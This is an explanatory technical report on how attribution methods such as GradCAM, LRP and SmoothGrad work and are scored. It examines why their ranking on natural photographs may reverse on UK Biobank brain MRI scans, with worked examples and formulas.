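# Explanation methods from natural images to brain scans: why their ranking can reverse

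## Attribution maps, brain scans and how a map is scored

An attribution map is an image that shows how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. If a network labels a photograph "wolf", an attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to that label, and the map shows these scores as colours over the photograph. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023) define it as an array with the same dimensions as the input, possibly after resizing. Other authors call it a saliency map or a heatmap.

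A classifier of wolves and huskies is the usual example of why attribution maps are useful. The researchers who built it deliberately chose training photographs in which the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier had good accuracy, but the attribution map gave high scores to the snow. Before a hospital relies on a network that reads brain scans, it would want to know whether the network uses a similarly incidental feature of the scans.

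Researchers developed and compared most attribution methods on photographs and only later applied them to brain scans. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of methods on photographs roughly reverses on brain scans. Understanding this finding requires some background on what the networks compute, what a brain scan is, and how attribution maps are scored.

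### What the network computes

Most of these networks are convolutional neural networks. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains them layer by layer for radiologists. The network receives the image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. For a greyscale image and a typical 3-by-3 kernel, the layer multiplies nine weights by the nine pixel values beneath them at each position and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. One kernel might respond to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones, and each produces its own feature map.

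Two simpler steps usually follow. The first is an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero. Then a pooling layer shrinks the feature maps, for instance by keeping the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width. The next convolution works on these smaller maps, so its kernels combine patterns that earlier kernels detected, over a wider patch of the original picture. After several rounds, the network represents complex patterns at a coarse resolution. Five halvings reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7. Finally, fully connected layers combine all the remaining values to produce the output. Networks for brain scans work the same way but use three-dimensional kernels.

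Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the known answers. In classification, the network has one output node per class, and a final function turns the node values into probabilities that add up to 1. In regression, it has a single output node that gives a number, such as a person's age or the volume of a brain structure.

This difference matters because an attribution map always explains one output node. A classifier therefore has a "wolf" map and a "husky" map for the same photograph, and a positive score in the wolf map marks evidence for "wolf". Researchers who want to locate the wolf can reasonably discard the negative scores. That is harder to justify in regression, where a region that lowers a predicted age from 70 to 62 informs the prediction as much as one that raises it. Siegel and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of every score for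 their brain tasks. According to Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, most attribution methods were first developed for classification. Extending them to regression is technically trivial, since there is only one node to explain, but some design choices made for classification may no longer make sense.

### A brain scan as data

A structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is a grid of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each with a single brightness value and no colour. The largest collection discussed in this report comes from UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 British volunteers that aimed to invite 100,000 of them back for imaging. *Image processing and Quality Control for the first 10,000 brain imaging datasets* (Alfaro-Almagro, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes the study's standard scan, which takes about five minutes and yields 208 by 256 by 256 voxels, each 1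 mm on a side.

That scan is T1-weighted, a setting that shows the shape and volume of the brain's tissues clearly. White matter appears bright, grey matter darker, and the fluid in the ventricles, the brain's cavities, nearly black. A second setting, T2 FLAIR, also suppresses the signal from fluid, but it shows certain kinds of white matter damage as bright spots, which radiologists call white matter hyperintensities.

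Before the scans go into a network, software removes the skull and registers each brain to a common template, usually MNI152. Linear registration shifts, rotates, stretches and shears the whole brain to fit the template as closely as possible. The result is a grid of 182 by 218 by 182 voxels, or about 7.2 million, compared with about 50,000 pixels in a photograph at the size standard networks take. After registration, a given coordinate falls in roughly the same structure in every person, although a linear transformation can't line up the individual folds of the cortex.

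Every brain scan shows the same object in the same place. A network trained on these scans has to detect how that object differs from one person to the next, often only slightly, rather than identify which object is present, as a network trained on photographs does.

Brain regions also vary together. People with large heads tend to have larger structures throughout the brain, age shrinks tissue and widens the ventricles across the whole brain, and differences between scanners affect all regions at once. Siegel and colleagues tested which voxels' brightness correlated with the volume of the left hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and found that only 11 percent of the significant voxels lay in or near the hippocampus. A network can therefore learn to predict hippocampal volume from the ventricles, which are bigger and easier to make out. The ventricles are then a proxy feature,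 a region that predicts the target only because it is correlated with the region that defines the target.

A photograph of a dog has layered structure: outlines and textures form eyes, ears and a muzzle, these form a head, and the head, legs and tail form a dog. This suits a network whose later layers assemble patterns from earlier ones. Siegel and colleagues argue that much of what matters in a brain scan lacks this structure. A white matter lesion is, for practical purposes, a set of voxels that are too bright, and the deep nuclei fade into their surroundings without a clear edge.

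The contrast is one of degree. The ventricles and the brain stem have borders as sharp as those of most photographed objects, and photographs also have entangled features (cows often appear with grass). But the difference is large enough that a method's success on photographs of dogs is weak evidence that it will work on nuclei in brain scans.

### Why a map is hard to check

Suppose a network classifies scans as showing dementia or not, and the map for one patient is brightest around the ventricles. The network may have relied on the ventricles, or it may have relied on something else, with the map bright there because the attribution method tends to put high scores on any strong border. The map alone can't show which explanation is right. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that nobody has a set of "perfect" attribution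 scores to compare with.

A map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the network actually used, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what experts or earlier studies consider relevant. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) points out that a map can have either property without the other. The map with its scores on the snow was faithful but implausible. The reverse case is more worrying, because if a map highlights the tumour when the network based its output on some quirk of the scanner, a radiologist can't tell it from a good map by looking at it.

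A faithful map also does not necessarily show every region the disease affects. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of an Alzheimer's classifier that needs only the medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the brain, to reach its best accuracy. Other regions may be just as diseased, but a faithful map would leave them blank.

Researchers check maps in three main ways. The most common is to compare the map with a ground-truth mask, the region a correct map should highlight. For photographs the mask is usually the outline of the labelled object, which assumes that the network used the object and ignored the background. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, doubt that assumption, and cite classifiers that miss a cow on a beach or report a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. They add that the object in a photograph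 tends to be large and central, so a map that just highlights the middle of the picture does well on some of these tests. They instead rendered artificial scenes of three to ten geometric shapes on a plain grey surface and trained a network to answer questions about them. For a question about the material of one small sphere, a correct map should highlight that sphere, since the background is designed to carry no information.

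Removal tests don't need a mask. The best-known version, deletion, blanks out pixels in order from the highest score to the lowest and records the network's output at each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. This comes closer to testing faithfulness directly, but a picture full of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Gevaert and colleagues reduce this problem by blanking at most 15 percent of the pixels. Another remedy is to retrain the network on blanked pictures, but the retrained network may use different parts of the image, in which case the test no longer applies to the original network.

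For some tasks, neither approach works well. Ageing affects regions all over the brain, so there is no obvious region to outline for a network that predicts age. Researchers can instead list the regions that earlier studies found to change with age and check whether the map ranks them highly. This measures plausibility, so a map would score lower if the network had found a real but unknown sign of ageing.

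The first and last kinds of test are harder to separate than they look, because the meaning of an overlap score depends on where the mask comes from. A radiologist's outline of a tumour can serve as a mask, but unless there is independent reason to think that the network used the tumour, the score measures agreement with the radiologist.

### Relevance mass accuracy and its chance level

The measure that matters most in what follows is relevance mass accuracy (RMA), which Arras and colleagues introduced. It is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the mask:

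$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of pixel or voxel $i$, $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the whole image. The scores must not be negative, so researchers first drop the negative ones or take absolute values.

For example, an object might cover four pixels of a 4-by-4 image. The map gives those four pixels scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 14. Of the twelve pixels outside the object, six get a score of 1 and six get 0. The total is 20, so the RMA is 14/20, or 0.70.

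Whether 0.70 is good depends on what an uninformative map would get. A map that gives all sixteen pixels the same score puts 4/16 of its total inside the mask, an RMA of 0.25. In general, a uniform map's RMA equals the mask's share of the image, and a map of random noise lands close to the same value. This chance level can be far higher in photographs than in brain scans. Siegel and colleagues left out every photograph whose mask covered more than half the picture, which kept 7,769 of 12,419 masks, so chance in their photographs could still approach 0.5. The caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, has a volume of roughly 4 cubic centimetres on each side, or 4,000 voxels. Out of 7.2 million voxels, that gives a chance level of about 0.0006. Leaving out the empty space around the brain raises it only to about 0.002.

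An RMA of 0.30 would thus be barely above chance for the photograph but about 500 times chance for the caudate over the full grid, so raw scores from the two domains can't sensibly be compared.

RMA also doesn't measure how much of the mask a map covers. A map with its entire score on a single pixel inside the mask gets a perfect 1. Arras and colleagues intended this, because a network may recognise an object from a part of it, and a measure that required full coverage would then penalise a correct map. But when the signal sits in two places, a map that finds one region and misses the other entirely also scores 1.

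A related measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. In the small example, the mask's four pixels have the four highest scores, so the rank accuracy is 1, while the RMA is 0.70. Low scores spread over the background reduce the RMA but don't affect the rank accuracy.

### When a ranking transfers, shifts or reverses

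Since raw scores aren't comparable across image domains, we compare the order of the methods instead. Suppose methods A, B and C have RMAs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on photographs. If they get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on brain scans, the ranking has transferred, even though every score fell. If B overtakes A while C stays last, the ranking has shifted. If C comes first and A last, the ranking has reversed, meaning that the methods that scored better on photographs score worse on brain scans.

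Rankings often shift. Gevaert and colleagues tested many explanation methods and quality measures on eight image datasets. They found that the results varied significantly between datasets and concluded that the measures should be recomputed for each use. Noise alone can also reverse the order of two methods with nearly equal scores.

A reversal is a stronger claim than a shift and has worse practical consequences. A shift makes the ranking from photographs an unreliable guide to brain scans, while a reversal means that a researcher who follows it will pick the worst method available. A reversal also suggests a systematic cause, more strongly when more methods were compared. If the two rankings were unrelated, three methods would still come out exactly reversed one time in six, and seven methods one time in 5,040.

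## How GradCAM, LRP and SmoothGrad work, and what they assume about images

GradCAM, LRP and SmoothGrad all start at one output node of a trained network and work backwards towards the image. GradCAM and SmoothGrad use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one value in the network changes. If brightening a voxel by 0.01 raises a predicted age by 0.002 years, the gradient at that voxel is 0.2. Backpropagation computes gradients by moving back from the output one layer at a time, multiplying by the weights along the way. A single pass gives the gradient for every voxel and for every value in the layers between. GradCAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, and SmoothGrad uses those at the voxels. LRP replaces the gradient with a rule for sharing out the output.

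### GradCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* to show which part of a photograph supports a label such as "tiger cat". It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where they expected neurons to respond to object parts and still have a rough position. Early layers locate patterns precisely but detect only simple ones, and fully connected layers no longer have positions.

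GradCAM begins by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ (the value before its conversion to a probability) over each feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $i,j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is large if more of pattern $k$, averaged over the whole picture, would raise the score for class $c$. The method then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative sums with zero:

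$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Finally, it enlarges this small grid to the size of the image by interpolating between the cells.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each 2 by 2. The first responds to whiskers and has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to floppy ears and has the value 3 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Their weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −1, so the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. After the ReLU, only the top left remains, so the "cat" map highlights the cat and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues intended this, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other objects. Their maps located objects less well without the ReLU.

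In a ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Siegel and colleagues used for both photographs and brains, the weighted sum has an exact meaning. The network ends by averaging each feature map over all positions and adding up the averages with one weight $w_k$ each:

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is therefore $w_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging over positions doesn't change it. Before the ReLU, the cells of the GradCAM map add up to the output minus the constant $b$, so the map correctly divides the output among the cells of the last layer. The difficulties come from the ReLU, the size of the cells, and treating a cell's value as information about the part of the image beneath it.

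The ReLU suits a classification question like "where is the cat?" better than a regression. Siegel and colleagues rescaled their targets so that the average person has the value 0. For someone with an unusually small caudate, the correct output is therefore negative, and the cells with the useful information will mostly lower the output. Standard GradCAM sets those cells to zero, and taking absolute values afterwards can't recover their original values.

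A cell's value also depends on far more than the patch beneath it. The kernel sizes and strides of a ResNet-50 allow one last-layer value to depend on a patch more than 400 pixels wide, which is larger than the photograph. The centre of that patch usually counts most, so a dog tends to activate the cells over it, although nothing in the training enforces this.

### The size of a GradCAM cell

The network's strides determine the resolution of the map. A stride is the number of positions a kernel moves at each step, so a stride of 2 halves the grid along each axis. On the 7 by 7 grid of a photograph, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

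The brain version comes from Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017), in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?*, who built three-dimensional ResNets to recognise actions in video. Their clips had only 16 frames, and the first layer halves height and width but not time. Applied to a brain scan, the published design treats one of the brain's axes as if it were time:

| Layer that shrinks the grid | Stride, first axis | Stride, other two axes | Grid for a 182 × 218 × 182 scan |
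|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 2 | 182 × 109 × 91 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 91 × 55 × 46 |
| Second block group | 2 | 2 | 46 × 28 × 23 |
| Third block group | 2 | 2 | 23 × 14 × 12 |
| Fourth block group | 2 | 2 | 12 × 7 × 6 |

The last layer divides the whole volume into 504 cells, each 16 by 32 by 32 mm. Each cell is about 16 cubic centimetres, about four times the volume of the caudate on one side. Siegel and colleagues used Hara's code but do not report the stride of the first layer. If they set it to 2 on every axis, the grid shrinks to 6 by 7 by 6 and each cell has about eight times the volume of one caudate.

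A dog that fills a quarter of a photograph covers about twelve cells, enough to show its rough shape. The caudate fills a quarter of one cell. If GradCAM put its entire score on a single cell containing the whole caudate, at most 4,000 of the cell's 16,384 voxels would lie in the mask, for an RMA of 0.24, which is still hundreds of times the chance level. A margin around the mask or a cutoff for low scores would raise the RMA somewhat. Coarse cells can therefore explain a blurred map, but not a map whose brightest spot is in the wrong part of the brain.

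Researchers can take the feature maps from an earlier layer instead. The third block group has cells of 8 by 16 by 16 mm, about half the volume of the caudate. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that GradCAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved to shallower layers of a ResNet. One likely reason is that GradCAM gives each feature map a single weight, $\alpha_k^c$. That is reasonable for a pattern such as a dog's ear, which is evidence for "dog" wherever it appears. But a pattern such as "dark on the left, bright on the right" appears all over the image and matters in only a few places, so averaging over the whole map hides where it matters.

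GradCAM makes a strong assumption about part-whole structure, which is that the last layer contains patterns specific enough to mean the same thing wherever they appear in the image. It also assumes that the relevant object spans at least a few cells of that layer's grid. It assumes nothing about edges, and its maps don't show them.

To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a map from Guided Backpropagation, a backward pass that also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. They call the product Guided GradCAM. They first tested how well GradCAM itself locates objects. They drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with the labelled box in ImageNet. GradCAM's box was wrong for 56.5 percent of the photographs, compared with 61.1 percent for boxes based on plain gradients.

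### LRP and its rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to divide up. The output node starts with a score equal to its own value. Each neuron then passes its score down to the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the voxels. (The LRP literature calls the score "relevance".)

The rules differ in how a neuron divides its score. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ above it, its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The basic rule, also called LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides the score $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

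$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The epsilon rule adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), makes the basic rule more stable. The z-plus rule replaces every negative $z_{ij}$ with zero in both numerator and denominator. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

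$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ this is the z-plus rule. The other common setting is $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$.

A neuron with three inputs shows how much the choice matters. Inputs A, B and C have activations 3, 3 and 2 and weights 2, 1 and −3, so they contribute 6, 3 and −6. The neuron's value is their sum, 3, and we set its score to 3 as well.

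| Input | Contribution | Basic | Epsilon ($\varepsilon = 1$) | z-plus | Alpha-2-beta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −6 | −6 | −4.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

Without C the neuron's value would be 9 instead of 3, so C has as large an effect as A. The basic rule gives A and C scores of equal size and opposite sign. The z-plus rule gives C a score of zero, so a map of these three inputs would leave it blank. If C were a region whose brightness lowers a predicted volume, the map would omit half of what the network compared.

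The alpha-2-beta-1 rule keeps C, but C's score is a poor measure of how much C contributed. The rule always gives the negative inputs a combined score of minus the neuron's score. Here C contributes −6 and gets −3. If C contributed only −1, the neuron's value and score would rise from 3 to 8, and C would get −8.

The epsilon rule keeps the proportions between A, B and C but loses part of the total, and it loses more when a neuron's input is weak and contradictory. The neuron in the example passes on three quarters of its score. One whose contributions nearly cancel, leaving a value of 0.1, would pass on only an eleventh.

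### The basic rule and Input × Gradient

Input × Gradient is a simpler method that multiplies each voxel's value by its gradient. In many networks it gives exactly the same map as the basic LRP rule. To see why, divide each neuron's score by its activation and call the result $c_i = R_i/a_i$. Above a ReLU, an active neuron's activation equals the sum in the denominator of the basic rule, so the rule becomes

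$$c_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,c_j$$

This is the formula for backpropagation. At the output, the score equals the value, so $c$ starts at 1, as the gradient does. Therefore $c_i$ is the gradient at every neuron, and a voxel's score is its value times its gradient.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the proof applies only to networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling. The neurons' constant terms, or biases, must also be either absent or included in the denominator. If they are in the denominator, they absorb some of the score, and the voxel scores no longer add up to the output. The equality fails for newer networks with other activation functions. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) gives the example of ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose hidden values can be negative.

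The equality also explains why maps from the basic rule look noisy. A ReLU network computes a function made up of many flat pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. Gibaru and Nyiri added tiny random noise (standard deviation 0.00001) to photographs given to the network VGG-16. The basic rule's map changed by 1.5 percent, while the maps from the other rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11 percent.

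### How researchers chose the rules

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. According to Siegel and colleagues, early advice on which LRP rule to use rested mostly on how the maps looked. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for example, reported that alpha-2-beta-1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the z-plus rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

In 2019 Montavon and colleagues compared maps from the basic rule with those from composite rule sets, which use different rules in different layers. The basic rule gave noisy maps in which objects were hard to make out, while the composite sets gave sparse maps with clear outlines. Noise became the usual reason for not using the basic rule in most of the network. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), for instance, recommends it only for the upper layers because it is too noisy elsewhere.

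Kohlbrenner and colleagues then tested composite sets of rules on photographs in 2020 and found that they located objects better. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes their version as using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. A variant adds a "flat" rule at the bottom of the network, which divides a neuron's score equally among its inputs, regardless of weights or brightness. In 2022 Pahde and colleagues chose the settings by systematic search. Siegel and colleagues list both groups among those who used the outlines of objects in photographs as a substitute for ground truth.

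*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies the z-plus rule to the convolutional layers to get maps with "high human interpretability and low amounts of noise". It also adds the flat rule, acknowledging that this makes the maps more readable but slightly less faithful. For one of its networks, a different rule gave equally stable maps that were more faithful.

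In photographs, an explanation method that identifies what the network used and one that highlights whatever has a sharp border will usually both highlight the object. Judging methods by how well they outline objects therefore can't distinguish between the two.

For the brain benchmark, Siegel and colleagues used four preset combinations of LRP rules from Zennit, a software library whose developers are close to the original LRP group. All four use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer. The convolutional layers use either alpha-2-beta-1 or z-plus, with or without a flat rule in the first layer. Because a ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, these combinations apply a rule that favours positive contributions in almost every layer. The flat rule also spreads each first-layer neuron's score over more inputs in three dimensions. The first kernel in Hara's design is 7 by 7 by 7,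 so the score is divided evenly among 343 voxels, compared with 49 pixels in the equivalent network for photographs.

### Why positive-only rules depend weakly on the class

When a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". With LRP's z-plus rule, the two maps are often nearly the same, because repeated averaging removes most of the difference between them.

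Take a network in which every layer has two neurons. In each layer the left neuron passes 70 percent of its score to the left neuron below and 30 percent to the right one, and the right neuron passes 40 percent left and 60 percent right. The "cat" map starts with the whole score on the left, and the "dog" map with the whole score on the right:

| Layers passed | "Cat" score, left / right | "Dog" score, left / right |
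|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 61 / 39 | 52 / 48 |
| 3 | 58 / 42 | 56 / 44 |

Each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers the two maps differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so the starting class has almost no effect and the shares in the lowest layers determine the map.

Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron passes 200 percent of its score straight down and −100 percent across, the shares still add up to 100 percent, but the gap between the two maps triples with every layer, so the class stays visible. However, this also produces large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel, which is the noise that researchers wanted to remove.

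The z-plus rule amounts to multiplying by one matrix of non-negative numbers per layer. Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can therefore change only the brightness or sign of the map, and normalisation removes differences in brightness.

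They then checked it on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z-plus maps for the two classes were nearly identical. More generally, they compared the maps for the correct class and a random class, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Methods with the convergence problem scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The problem also affected alpha-2-beta-1, even though it keeps some negative scores, and Excitation Backprop, which, as Arras and colleagues point out, is the z-plus rule applied in all layers. The basic rule did not have the problem. GradCAM and SmoothGrad avoid it by construction because they use the true gradient.

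Composite sets only partly help. Sixt and colleagues found that with a composite set in VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the class could affect the brightness of broad areas of the map, but not which details stood out within them. In ResNet-50, a composite set did not solve the problem even at that coarse scale. The brain benchmark uses a three-dimensional ResNet-50 with composite sets of this kind.

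Gibaru and Nyiri, in November 2026, also found that the LRP rules differ on VGG-16 in how much their maps depend on the class, and in faithfulness and localization. Their theory derives the rules from one principle but uses a different reference flow for each, so it doesn't support treating them as interchangeable approximations to a single correct map.

There are two reasons for caution in reading these results. First, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that maps from such rules have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. Second, the paper agrees that the maps often stay nearly the same when someone randomizes the network's weights, but argues that they show the input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. If so, the maps are informative, though not about what RMA tests.

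In regression, there is no second class to confuse with the first, but the late layers still have little influence on the map. If a network detects both the ventricles and the caudate in its early layers and uses only the caudate at the end, a positive-only map may still show both. Sixt and colleagues thought this might be harmless for Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected. By the same reasoning, it is a serious problem when only one small structure is relevant.

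LRP's basic rule assumes little about images. The composite rule sets assume that the evidence for a whole is mainly a sum of positive evidence from its parts. They set no minimum object size, since scores reach individual voxels. They also favor edges, though less explicitly. Scores can only pass through active neurons, and many early kernels respond to edges, so a map dominated by the early layers tends to trace strong borders. On photographs, this looks like a good outline of the object.

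### SmoothGrad

The plain gradient of a voxel is a reasonable attribution score, but the jumps between the flat pieces of a ReLU network make it erratic. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to the image several times, computing the gradient for each noisy copy and averaging:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

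Suppose an output depends on a single voxel through $f(x) = 5\max(0, x-1)$. The gradient is 0 at $x = 0.99$ and 5 at $x = 1.01$, although the two inputs are nearly identical. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to many copies of each input, some copies fall on each side of the kink at $x = 1$, and the gradients average about 2.3 and 2.7 respectively. These averages better describe how the output responds near the two inputs.

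Siegel and colleagues used Zennit's default settings of 20 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.1, which means the noise has a standard deviation of one tenth of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values. If the random part of the gradient were independent from copy to copy, averaging 20 copies would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Some graininess remains, and they blurred all the brain maps with a 4 mm wide filter before scoring them.

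The average gradient is also the gradient of the average output, so a SmoothGrad map shows how the network's output, averaged over noisy versions of the scan, would respond to a change in each voxel. This is close to the network's response on the clean scan if the network behaves much the same with and without noise. But if noise at a tenth of the brightness range hides the faint contrast that the network relies on, the map describes how the network behaves without its main cue. A few extremely bright voxels make this more likely, because they widen the range and so increase the noise everywhere.

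SmoothGrad gives a voxel a high score if the output is sensitive to it, whether the voxel lies on a border or inside a uniform region, and doesn't multiply the score by the voxel's brightness. It makes no assumptions about edges, parts and wholes, or object size, although the blurring afterwards makes details of a few millimetres hard to separate.

Its weakness is that an input can contribute to the output even when the output isn't sensitive to it. When a photograph shows a dog very clearly, small changes to the dog may no longer affect the output, so the gradient there can be close to zero even though the dog is the whole reason for the label. A simple example is $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with the input and levels off at 1. At $x = 3$, the input has produced the entire output, but the gradient is 0, and adding a small amount of noise to $x$ leaves it at 0.

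### Methods that need a reference input

Integrated Gradients solves the levelling-off problem by comparing the image $x$ with a reference image $x'$. It moves from the reference to the image in small steps along a straight line and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

In the example, as the input moves from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a score of 1, the full output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and for the reference.

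DeepLift reaches a similar result without the intermediate steps. It runs the network once on the image and once on the reference, and replaces each gradient in the backward pass with the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, this ratio is also 1/3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that a common version of DeepLift converges to Integrated Gradients when the changes are small. Among the methods with a modified backward pass, only DeepLift clearly passed the tests by Sixt and colleagues, who count the basic LRP rule as a gradient method. In DeepLift, positive and negative scores can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLift failed too.

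Both methods give different maps for different references. Suppose a voxel has brightness 5 and each unit of brightness adds 2 to the output. Its score is 10 against a reference of 0 and −2 against a reference of 6. A voxel whose brightness equals the reference always scores 0, however much the network relies on it.

The usual reference for photographs is an image of zeros, and people can more or less accept black as "nothing there". Siegel and colleagues object that zero in a brain scan stands for tissue outside the brain or for a scanning error, so comparing a scan with an image of zeros amounts to asking how the prediction would change if the brain were missing. They raise the same objection to Input × Gradient, which implicitly compares with zero.

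Their preprocessing subtracts 232.55 from each scan's brightness values and then divides by 414.41, according to a companion manuscript. Empty space therefore enters the network as −0.56, and zero corresponds to a raw brightness of about 233. This makes the zero image a uniform grey block rather than empty space. No scan in the training data looks like that either, so the objection still applies in a different form.

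Sarpong and Commey list the population mean, a random sample from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image as alternative references. A large sample of real scans would be the most defensible for brains, but Siegel and colleagues found that it required too much computation at 7.2 million voxels per scan. For DeepLift they used the average of 10,000 training scans. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since a voxel counts only where a person differs from the average. But linear registration does not align the folds of the cortex, so the average scan is blurred in a way that individual scans are not. Siegel and colleagues call such a reference ad hoc.

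SmoothGrad needs no reference image, which is one reason given for recommending it over Input × Gradient and DeepLift. But the user must choose a noise level, which also determines the images used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey say that every attribution method involves a choice of comparison images, and they recommend that researchers report such choices along with the map.

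## The UK Biobank benchmark: brain scans with a known right answer

Multiple sclerosis destroys brain tissue, and the ventricles widen as the tissue around them shrinks. Networks that estimate age from a brain scan tend to overestimate the age of people with such diseases. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age from T2 FLAIR scans. To find out which parts of the scan raise the estimate, they made attribution maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy volunteers of similar sex, age, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background.

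They kept only the scores that raised the predicted age, smoothed the maps, and tested voxel by voxel whether patients differed from healthy volunteers. Around the lateral ventricles, patients had higher scores than volunteers in the maps from LRP, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, but lower scores in the maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient. A second network with different random starting weights produced the same split.

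A researcher who used only LRP would conclude that the network wrongly counts the enlarged ventricles of multiple sclerosis as a sign of age. One who used only SmoothGrad would conclude that it has learned to discount the ventricles in people with the disease, perhaps, as Siegel and colleagues suggest, because the training set contained some undiagnosed cases. They argue that these conclusions cannot both be true. This is slightly too strong, because the methods measure different things. Wide ventricles could add years to the age estimate even if slightly wider ones would add no more. LRP, which measures contributions, would then highlight the ventricles, while SmoothGrad, which measures sensitivity, would not. But DeepLift also measures contributions, and its maps agreed with SmoothGrad's. Nobody knows how the network treats the ventricles, so the example can't show which maps are right.

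Most published work relies on the methods in the first camp. In one review of medical imaging, Siegel and colleagues counted 23 uses of GradCAM or its close variants on brain scans and 5 of LRP. In a second review, they counted 9 uses of GradCAM or its variants, 3 of LRP and 1 of SmoothGrad.

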